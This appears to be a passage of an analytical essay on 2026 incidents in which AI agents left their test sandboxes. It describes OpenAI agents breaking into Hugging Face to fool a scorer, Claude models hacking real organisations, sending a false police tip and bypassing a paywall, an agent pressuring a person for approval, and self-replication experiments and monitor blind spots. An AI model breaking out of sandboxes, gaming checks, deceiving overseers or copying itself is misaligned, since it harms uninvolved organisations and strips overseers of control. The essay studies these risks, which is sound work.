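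Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, focus on what OpenAI's staff decided. A team noticed forbidden internet access on 26 May but didn't shut anything down. After a monitoring alert a month later, staff advised that the test could continue. Another alert in early July led to partial fixes, and OpenAI resumed the work days before the attack. About nine weeks passed between the first warning and the final shutdown. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable, and they worry that words like "rogue" will help the company defend itself. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains more broadly that such metaphors misdirect public concern.

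In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, computer scientist Cal Newport objects to agents that act on a language model's suggestions for long periods without supervision. Each suggestion may be reasonable, but after thousands of steps the result can drift far from the original goal, like a message in a game of telephone.

Newport first described the "swarm" of agents as a routine way of dividing up work, in which one main program hands small jobs to others. He corrected this on 1 September, noting that METR's report implied OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent agents, so most of those that cooperated had not been set up as a team. This makes the cooperation more remarkable than he had suggested, though he also said that OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model towards cooperation, which might have made the cooperation "somewhat expected".

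Newport also distrusts the alarming remarks in the agents' written reasoning. Models sometimes give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how they reached an answer, and they were trained on many science fiction stories about AI running amok. This is a good reason not to infer malice from a few quotations, but it matters less for the main facts, because OpenAI and Hugging Face could see what the agents had done without relying on what they wrote. One of Newport's readers replied that talking about an agent's goals also helps predict its behavior. For example, the agents might have acted differently if they hadn't expected someone to check how they got their answers.

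### Liability and limits on agents

Kapoor and Narayanan, Newport, and Nguyen and colleagues all want companies to be held accountable for what their agents do. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and cuts the chance of $1 billion in damage to other people by five percentage points. It prevents $50 million of damage on average, so it is worth taking. But a company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage would avoid just $5 million in expected payments, so it would save money by skipping the precaution. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would have good reason to take the precaution.

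Enforcement has begun, at least in the form of investigations by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Nguyen and colleagues, who list these inquiries, want investigators to start with the decisions of OpenAI's managers instead of asking why the model behaved as it did.

However, liability works best for recoverable harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns and no court could award damages after humanity had lost control of its institutions. The precautions that liability encourages might still prevent worse harms.

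Newport would go further and have companies stop running such experiments. He thinks a person conversing with a model trained in hacking could improve cybersecurity more safely than an unsupervised agent could. A reader objected that long-running agents can do things that supervised systems cannot, and that having a person approve every request "doesn't scale". Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this concern. They warned in 2025 that people who must approve everything tend either to approve requests without scrutiny or to lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer research on better methods of control, usable tools based on existing methods, and standards for how AI companies run themselves.

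Some of these remedies appeal even to people who expect much faster progress. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), proponents of the normal-technology view and the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, agreed that AI should not autonomously control critical systems. Both groups also supported independent audits. The first measure addresses handoffs of control to AI, while audits could also catch neglect.

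### What negligence leaves unexplained

Negligence explains why OpenAI's agents had a way out, but not why they used it to break into another company. The kind of system also mattered, since an ordinary program in the same environment would have stopped with an error message when it couldn't do its task. One of Newport's readers argued that the agents had pursued their goals intelligently and persistently, which doesn't fit the picture of a garbled message very well.

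Misra answers that the agents' training rewarded this kind of behaviour. He may well be right, but this also worries Christiano, because OpenAI never wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this point. They think methods already known would have prevented the attack, but they don't think controlling more capable agents is a solved problem.

Competition also makes carelessness likely. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* outlines an argument for AI risk that includes the premise that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy very capable agents. Suppose ten developers each have a 90% chance of getting through a year without a serious lapse. If their lapses are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so a safety plan that works only if every developer is careful would probably fail.

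Narayanan and Kapoor reply that other industries have escaped such races. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all cut corners until regulation made them bear more of the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and prospered, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Their counterexample is social media, where companies had less reason to be careful because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product.

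Harm caused by AI agents could be easy or hard to trace. In July, OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement in an attack four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, so tracing that attack was more like tracing a car crash. Cotra fears that a rogue deployment could stay hidden, which would make it much harder to trace. Industries have also tended to learn from accidents, but this works only if people are still able to write new rules after each one.

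The writer Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, complains that AI leaders underestimate people by assuming they will be "completely powerless to intervene". He criticizes Amodei's warning about a botnet (many hijacked computers under one controller), among others. Experts also doubted that warning, according to Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Sharp adds that in 2019 Amodei and his colleagues considered GPT-2, a far weaker model, too dangerous to release. That record is a reason to discount Amodei's forecasts somewhat. But in July, OpenAI's staff had weeks to intervene and stop the test, and they chose to let it run.

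### Whether neglect counts as giving access

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to give an AI access. If a homeowner leaves the front door unlocked, an insurer may refuse to pay for a stolen television, but nobody would say the owner lent it to the thief. The owner can be partly to blame for the loss without having agreed to it.

Newport, and Nguyen and colleagues, mainly want to know who is responsible. For that question, leaving access open is much like giving it, because OpenAI could have closed the way out and had good reason to. But the intuition that danger requires a handoff is about what people decide, and nobody decided that the agents should reach Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had kept a promise never to put AI in charge of anything dangerous, the attack would still have happened.

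OpenAI neglected to close a way out of its own test environment, and the agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, which had no say in that environment and had not given them access. Hugging Face's safety depended partly on precautions at OpenAI that it had no way to check.

The claim that AI is dangerous only when people give it access becomes almost impossible to disprove if all neglect counts as giving access. Nearly every break-in exploits a flaw that somebody could have fixed, so even if an AI took over half the internet, careless programmers would count as having given it access.

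A narrower definition would count neglect only when someone skipped a precaution that was known and affordable. By that standard, OpenAI probably did give its agents a way out. But the precautions a reasonable owner should take depend on how capable the attackers are, so the same security that was adequate against the agents of 2024 may be careless against those of 2026.

The rest of the disagreement is about facts. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that methods of control can keep pace with AI's capabilities if companies and governments invest in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get past whatever people build. If an agent escaped from an environment that used all the known precautions, it would be hard to blame carelessness. If increasingly capable agents stayed inside such environments for years, Kapoor and Narayanan would have much better grounds for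 optimism, although the precautions might still fail against a superintelligence.

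## Whether AI agents can reach computers nobody gave them

OpenAI ran the test that led to the July attack without several precautions it uses elsewhere, so the attack is poor evidence about whether a well-built sandbox would contain an AI. But the first premise requires only that an AI can reach computers nobody assigned to it, and many computers on the internet have careless owners. Companies and governments disclosed several cases of AIs reaching unassigned computers in 2026, the largest being the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra treats that attack as a step towards a takeover and others treat it as plain negligence, but they largely agree on what happened.

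### The test

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran many agents at once, each in its own sandbox, and didn't intend them to reach the internet or communicate with one another.

An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the attack. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

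OpenAI wanted to see the most these models could do, so it left out the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and the standing instructions that tell agents to stay within bounds. It also didn't run its monitors on the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. The misconduct seems to have arisen mainly when agents kept trying to do tasks they couldn't do.

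### From the first unintended access to the last shutdown

The main dates come from OpenAI's two accounts of the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they let the test continue |
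| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI prompts staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and then tells the public |

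The alert that stopped the tests came 54 days after the first unintended access. Some staff had known part of what happened since May, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board when they dealt with the outage in July. Hugging Face noticed the intruders without OpenAI's help and cut off their access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert.

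METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents sent about 70,000 messages, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private collections of code, obtained a limited amount of internal data, and collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts and messaging system. They also altered some private code, but the change was never used. They went from a single server to administrator access in several parts of the network in under 13 hours. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the agents in less than five days.

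The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and stored material for the attack in someone's account at another company. The attack does not appear to have affected either company's own systems.

Inside OpenAI, the agents eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster (a group of linked computers) and some of the credentials for other systems. A second unreleased model took part in this last stage, using material the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

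OpenAI ended the incident by stopping the tests, deleting 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down the whole family of research models, but six days later it found and shut down one more version, which was little used.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents carried out the attack because they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and expected to find them at Hugging Face.

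METR and Redwood instead say that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, although some did want solutions to particular tasks. The two groups found that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden answer for any task. But the agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

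OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, mostly agrees with the investigators. It adds that OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its answer, so none of this improved the agents' scores.

The agents were like a student who already has the answers and breaks into the school to avoid being caught, rather than one who breaks in to steal them. This is more worrying because the agents were trying to defeat a check on their own behaviour. However, the check was automatic, and the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

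OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or how competently OpenAI investigated it. Almost all their evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, covering 7–13 July. They took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

Their findings about the agents' aims are fairly strong because they read the agents' reasoning and messages from the main days of the attack. Most of what the public knows about events in May and June, and on OpenAI's own network after 13 July, comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired. Forlini points out that OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents. If it told them to succeed by any means, their conduct would be somewhat less surprising.

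Neither account describes an agent that pursued a goal unconnected with the test. In the closest case, OpenAI observed that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is a small but real example of an instrumental goal, and it appeared without anyone training the agents to want power. But the group was still trying to pass the test, and collecting passwords for a few days for that purpose is very different from wanting to keep them afterwards.

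The agents also disagreed. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". Copies of a model may react differently to the same messages even if they share their training, which makes it harder to assume they would all act together. But 700 agents joined the attack despite the objections.

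### Doors that people left open

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 141,006 test runs it found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into the systems of a real organisation. It later found a fourth that the first search had missed. All four took place in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

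The models therefore reached the internet through neglect, and then gained access to organisations that had no part in the test. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, and 15 outside systems ran it in the hour or so before it was removed. An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed anything.

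Anthropic initially said the models had believed they were in a simulation, but in September it withdrew that explanation as too strong. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet, but repeatedly interpreted it in ways that let it carry on. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So a false belief is at most part of the explanation, and telling an agent more about its surroundings may not be enough to stop it.

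Agents have also acted outside their assigned tasks when people deliberately gave them internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. In 9 of 43 runs, the model did things outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five. The rate in Anthropic's first search was about one in 23,500, but most of its test environments had no internet connection. Although this means the two rates aren't comparable, they suggest that an open connection matters a great deal.

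In the institute's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, an agent also tried to pressure a person whose approval it needed. KRDO quotes the institute as calling this the first deception "of this severity" it had seen directed at a real person without prompting. Getting permission by deception counts as taking access. The institute found no evidence of harm.

All these agents were told to hack something, but in June an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal without such instructions, while working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). It opened both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI didn't know about it for months, and *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) describes the prime minister's angry response. The case involved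 only one agent and one website, but it shows that an agent can enter systems without permission while doing ordinary work.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Three developers have reported similar incidents, so it is hard to attribute them to one company's unusual training methods.

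### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers smaller incidents, some of them on US federal, state and local government websites. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms and reached restricted data. It also got around limits on its own tool for reading web pages. In most of these incidents, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence".

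In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a police site about unsolved killings. It filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the site did not describe the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

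The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found out on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

The tip is disturbing, but it is weak evidence for the first premise because anyone may fill in that form, so the model didn't get past a barrier. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports a case that fits the premise better, in which Claude, without paying or asking anyone, obtained vote totals that are normally for sale. It did not see or change any voter registration records.

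Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal impact. That seems right for the cases it describes, but outsiders can't easily check because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly to protect them. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, which suggests it worries about more than the harm already done.

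### Some computers and any computer

Nobody at Hugging Face, the Australian health department or the companies in Anthropic's tests decided to let an AI in. Today's AI systems can therefore reach *some* computers nobody assigned to them, so the first premise is true in its weaker form. The stronger form, that an AI could reach *any* computer it targeted, is far from established.

None of these cases required superhuman ability. Anthropic describes the methods in its first three incidents as basic. The attack on Hugging Face was much more sophisticated, since the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in both companies' protections, but skilled human hackers do this too. The agents were exceptional in their numbers and persistence. They also got in each other's way and spent days trying to fool a scorer that wasn't checking. In these respects they looked more like Karnofsky's large population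 of human-level workers than Bostrom's single brilliant strategist.

A superhuman system would presumably find more ways in, so it could probably reach more computers than these cases show. But it would still need some path to its target. Hugging Face runs a public service that accepts files from strangers, while a military network may accept nothing from outside, and Steckler's helicopters had no connection to break into. Which computers an AI can reach matters more than how many, and these cases provide little evidence about targets like the military network or the helicopters.

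There is also some evidence that good sandboxes work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company's August review of recent tests of unreleased models found no example of a model breaking out of its own sandbox tooling to reach outside resources it was not supposed to. Models did exploit mistakes in how staff had set up sandboxes, but they did not compromise anything outside. The review used automated monitors, and an earlier automated search had missed an incident, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

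### How much the tests reveal about deployed systems

Most of the serious incidents took place in hacking tests with safeguards turned down. OpenAI later found that adding the software and standing instructions used in customers' versions could reduce its research agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that one of its deployed filters would have blocked its three main incidents. Ordinary customers are therefore much less likely to see such behaviour than the test results alone suggest.

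A hundredfold reduction can still leave many break-ins. Suppose one test run in 100 led to a break-in and safeguards cut this to one in 10,000. A company whose agents carried out a million comparable tasks would still have about 100 break-ins. The real number would probably be far lower because most customers' tasks are much less risky than a hacking test, but agents now do enormous amounts of work.

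The companies also tested these safeguards after the event. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the attack, then found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Staff would still have had to act on the alert, and those who received one on 27 June let the test continue. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed Mythos 5 altogether, because it too accepted the model's written claims that everything was simulated.

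The unprotected tests may be more relevant to whether a superhuman AI could threaten humanity, because a new model runs inside a company before customers can use it. The model that did most of the damage in July was never meant for customers. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought in tests where its most capable models use tools, which should narrow the gap in protection between tests and products. Others may be less careful, and OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable hacking ability soon. Anyone who runs a copy of one can leave the safeguards out.

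Newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The measured improvement is large, but the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to real systems. Even a much lower rate would add up over many tasks. If an agent had a 3% chance of leaving its sandbox on each task, and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one escape in 100 tasks would be about 95%. A company that runs thousands of agents still needs a sandbox that can contain a model that tries to leave.

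## Whether such agents could stay in operation against resistance

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's own hardware, so the company could end the attack by stopping its tests. An agent would be harder to stop if it ran on computers nobody was watching and kept making new copies of itself. The second premise is that an AI could keep running this way while people tried to remove it.

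### Amodei's botnet forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that a swarm as misaligned as the July agents, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within 6 to 12 months, or between about March and September 2027. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

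The world could recover from a loss of that size, since even $500 billion is less than half of one percent of what the world economy produces in a year. Persistence matters more than the sum, because a botnet that nobody could remove could keep causing damage.

Amodei did not explain how the swarm would get into so many computers, which of them would run its models, or why people couldn't clear it out. Sabin notes that Amodei seemed to extrapolate from the July agents, whose safeguards OpenAI had turned off for the test. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed that the industry should slow down, but this doesn't mean he endorsed the forecast. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Amodei's commercial interest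 is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

### What security specialists doubt

The internet consists of many different networks and technologies, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over all of it would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

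Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, thinks persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers. An accident in 2024 illustrates this risk. Ortutay recalls that one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. But most of the affected computers were working again within two weeks. Dependence on one supplier lets damage spread widely at once, but it also lets defenders organise the repair from one place. The example therefore supports Amodei's claim about damage better than his claim about persistence.

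Another objection is that an AI swarm would cost more to run than an ordinary botnet. A botnet is cheap because its program is small and the owners of the hijacked devices pay for the electricity, but a swarm also needs models and a lot of compute. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". He points out that companies selling access to models can monitor customers and cut them off. Attackers who use open-weight models avoid that control but still have to pay for compute.

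Agents are easiest to stop when they run on closed models, whose files stay with the developer. An agent that works through the developer's service stops when the developer closes the account, unless it has somehow obtained a copy of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Anthropic has already seen hackers switch to such models when Claude's safeguards got in the way. Stopping agents that run on these models depends on how well their access to compute can be limited.

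### Who could host a strong model

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely soon because the leading models need "massive data centers just to run them", and very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. He would worry more if there were evidence that these models could replicate themselves on other systems. People might then shut down one copy only to find another in a country they couldn't reach.

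His argument applies better to large numbers of copies than to one. The chips that run a model have to hold its parameters, the numbers it learned during training, in memory. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need 13 chips, or about two data-centre servers, which commonly contain eight chips each. But a million digital workers would need almost 70,000 H100s, at the rate Denain and his co-authors estimated for OpenAI, and few sites have that many.

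Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, says an AI's original developer couldn't unplug it if it found a way to run on a cloud provider's computers. The AI might pay for the service, or someone else might be paying without knowing it was there. From there it could hack more hardware or get money, such as Bitcoin.

The cloud provider could still shut the agent down, so the scenario depends on the provider not finding out. Money seems a smaller obstacle. If an H100 cost $2 an hour to rent, enough chips for 1,000 digital workers would cost about $1.2 million a year, which a modest business could afford. At least one agent has already gone after money. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent, described by scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba,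 that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Earning a steady income under a false identity would be much harder.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers had been testing whether models could copy themselves well before Amodei's forecast. In *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato, Christiano and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. They warned that it might be much harder to set limits on what a system could do once it had this ability.

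In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's files out, setting up copies on new computers, and staying on those computers for long periods. The last of these matters most for the second premise. The models they tested were good at obtaining compute but struggled to set up copies and keep lasting access. They concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but were improving rapidly.

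A year later, models could complete the whole process against easy targets. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a test server and install a working model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Released | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
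| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

GPT-5.4 succeeded in only about 15% of its 82 runs, partly because it refused in 46 of them. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own files, so they copied an open-weight model called Qwen3.5 instead. This showed that they could install a model on a computer they had broken into, but not that they could escape their developers.

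Some open-weight models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, the researchers gave it a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and the new copies continued to Finland and then India without further human help. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

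These results partly meet Thickstun's challenge by showing that models can replicate on other systems. But every target had one deliberately easy flaw and no defences. A larger Qwen model also became less reliable along the chain, succeeding in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. Multiplying these rates gives about one chance in 1,000 of getting through all three without a failed attempt. A real agent could try again, but each failure on a guarded network would give defenders another chance to notice it.

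More importantly, nobody in the experiment tried to remove the copies. It tested whether a model could spread, so it provides very little evidence about whether one could survive a determined effort to remove it.

### A botnet of television boxes

Malware that carries its own AI model needs computers that can run it. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, described a working prototype that used an AI model on the infected computer. The prototype needed a high-end machine, and most computers had no suitable chip.

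Zhou and Freeman investigated for Anthropic whether cheap household devices might be enough to run such agents (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). According to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026), they bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran one of Google's open-weight models across them. The model produced less than half a token a second. At that speed, the boxes would need more than two days to produce 100,000 tokens, and GPT-5 needed at least that many for a software task that takes a person an hour.

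Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. In a simplified test, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole process on a small simulated network. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and say replicators may be possible soon after.

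Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) say the experiments did not show self-replication, because they were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere. Zhou and Freeman don't claim that such replicators already exist, though the objection would be strong if they did. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study interesting but detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after the summer's incidents, but warned against treating it as a prediction.

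The study itself gives a more serious reason for doubt, which is how little computing power a botnet has. A botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. Stanciuc reports that a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips. At the rate estimated for OpenAI, 40 chips could run about 600 digital workers, fewer than the 700 or so agents that joined the July attack. Running a million workers would take about 3.4 billion such devices, so a botnet like this could not run anywhere near Karnofsky's 320 million copies.

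Such an agent would also spread slowly. Even if the number of copies doubled every day, about the fastest rate the researchers expect, spreading from one device to two million would take three weeks. During that time, internet providers could look for large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and quarantine the affected customers.

Suppose the number of copies doubles in each period, and defenders then remove a fraction *f* of them. The number changes by a factor of 2(1 − *f*) each period, so it shrinks only if defenders remove more than half. After ten periods, about 11% of the original number remains if they remove 60% each time, but the number grows about sixfold if they remove 40%. If defenders stop too early, the surviving copies can start multiplying again. Many of these would probably be on devices whose owners never update them, such as television boxes.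 A replicator could plausibly survive for years this way, although running on such devices would not give it much power.

An AI would need data-centre chips to run many copies of a strong model. Anthropic thinks small replicators might find ways to reach these chips, according to Geo News. But the chips are expensive, so their owners have good reason to investigate missing capacity, and they can switch the machines off. Household devices therefore protect an AI better against shutdown but provide far less compute.

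Cotra most fears a hidden deployment inside an AI company. Such a deployment might avoid this trade-off, because compute is plentiful there and the company would have to find the copies before it could stop them.

### Low risk because of limited ability

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

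This is good evidence that AI models could not have survived a determined attempt to remove them in July. It is much less reassuring about 2027, because protection that depends on a model being unable to do something weakens with each improvement in its abilities. Protection from good monitoring or reliable training might last longer. METR's judgement is compatible with Amodei's forecast, which assumes a swarm more capable than the July agents but no better aligned.

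### Whether defenders can keep up

An AI that stays on other people's computers depends on unfixed flaws, and AI now finds such flaws in large numbers. *Anthropic Just Broke Software Forever*, from daily.dev, reports that Claude Mythos discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic limited access to a few large technology companies and committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million to open-source security.

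Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they fix it before an attacker uses it. A large company such as Google can act quickly, but Ortutay reports that smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch software and build defences.

The average number of known flaws still open equals the rate at which people find them multiplied by the time it takes to fix one. Suppose researchers find two serious flaws a month in the software that two organisations use. An organisation that takes a month to install each repair has two flaws open on average, while one that takes two years has 48. If AI makes discovery four times faster, the averages rise to 8 and 192. The first organisation could get back to two by installing repairs in about a week. The second would have to install them within six months just to return to 48.

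In the long run, the same tools could favour defenders. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, and each repair removes one from every computer that installs it. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a service that looks for flaws in open-source projects that ask for it. It also lists research on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. If developers could verify most new software this way, attackers would have fewer flaws to find. But this would do little to protect equipment already in use, or people who give away their passwords.

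Updating software may not be enough if the cryptography it relies on is weak. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

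Computers use cryptography to check that an update comes from its maker. A weakness there could let attackers in through the update system, but the companies haven't said whether the affected algorithms are used for this. It is encouraging that the companies that found the problem warned people and that a replacement already exists. But if two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third could probably do the same, so secrecy may not protect anyone for long. Organisations that take years to install an ordinary patch will probably be slow to replace their cryptography too.

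### What the developers have done

AI companies have announced several precautions since the summer. Most of them reduce the chance that a dangerous system will escape, but few would help remove one that already had.

Anthropic's first step was to promise outside evaluators employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, points out that this did not commit Anthropic to pausing or slowing its training. Evaluators could still help against hidden deployments. OpenAI's staff had weeks of warning before the July attack, and an outsider with a duty to report incidents might have raised the alarm. But agents also communicated through websites outside the company. They left about 18,000 posts on one German programmers' wiki, and researchers later found at least ten more sites. Evaluators inside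 one company might not see such activity, and they have no authority over people running open-weight models.

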